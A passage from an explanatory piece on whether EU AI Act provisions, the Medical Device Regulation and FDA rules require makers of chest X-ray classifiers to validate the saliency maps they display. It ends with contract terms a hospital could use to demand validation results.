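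Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must tolerate errors and faults, and the supplier must take appropriate measures against threats that include poisoned training data, altered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. This article comes closest to covering the attacks described here, but its examples concern the system's output and do not mention saliency maps. The duties could also narrow before 2028, because the European Union now allows the Commission to limit a requirement where product legislation already gives equivalent protection.

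Suppliers and hospitals must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use these systems. A hospital that displays saliency maps could use this training to teach clinicians that colour outside the lungs may mean the model is using the wrong evidence. Until the other duties begin, the EU's Medical Device Regulation still governs the classifier's safety, performance and IT security.

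### Whether anyone must validate the map

None of these FDA or EU rules expressly requires a manufacturer to prove that a saliency map is faithful. The US regulation on image analysers requires evidence about readers' performance, and the fourth criterion for decision support doesn't apply to X-ray classifiers. Even if the final version of the FDA's AI guidance recommended validating explanations, the recommendation would not be binding.

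The EU AI Act offers the best argument that suppliers are indirectly required to test their saliency maps. If a supplier provides a map as the tool for interpreting the output, a misleading map could prevent the human oversight that Article 14 requires, so a regulator might expect evidence that the map works. But the Act sets no faithfulness test or pass mark, and a supplier could argue that instructions and performance figures meet the requirement without any map.

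Even without a rule, a hospital's purchase contract can require the supplier to provide the editing and randomisation results, the raw map values for the reference set and notice of any update that changes them. The contract can also give the hospital the right to switch the overlay off if the supplier fails to provide these.
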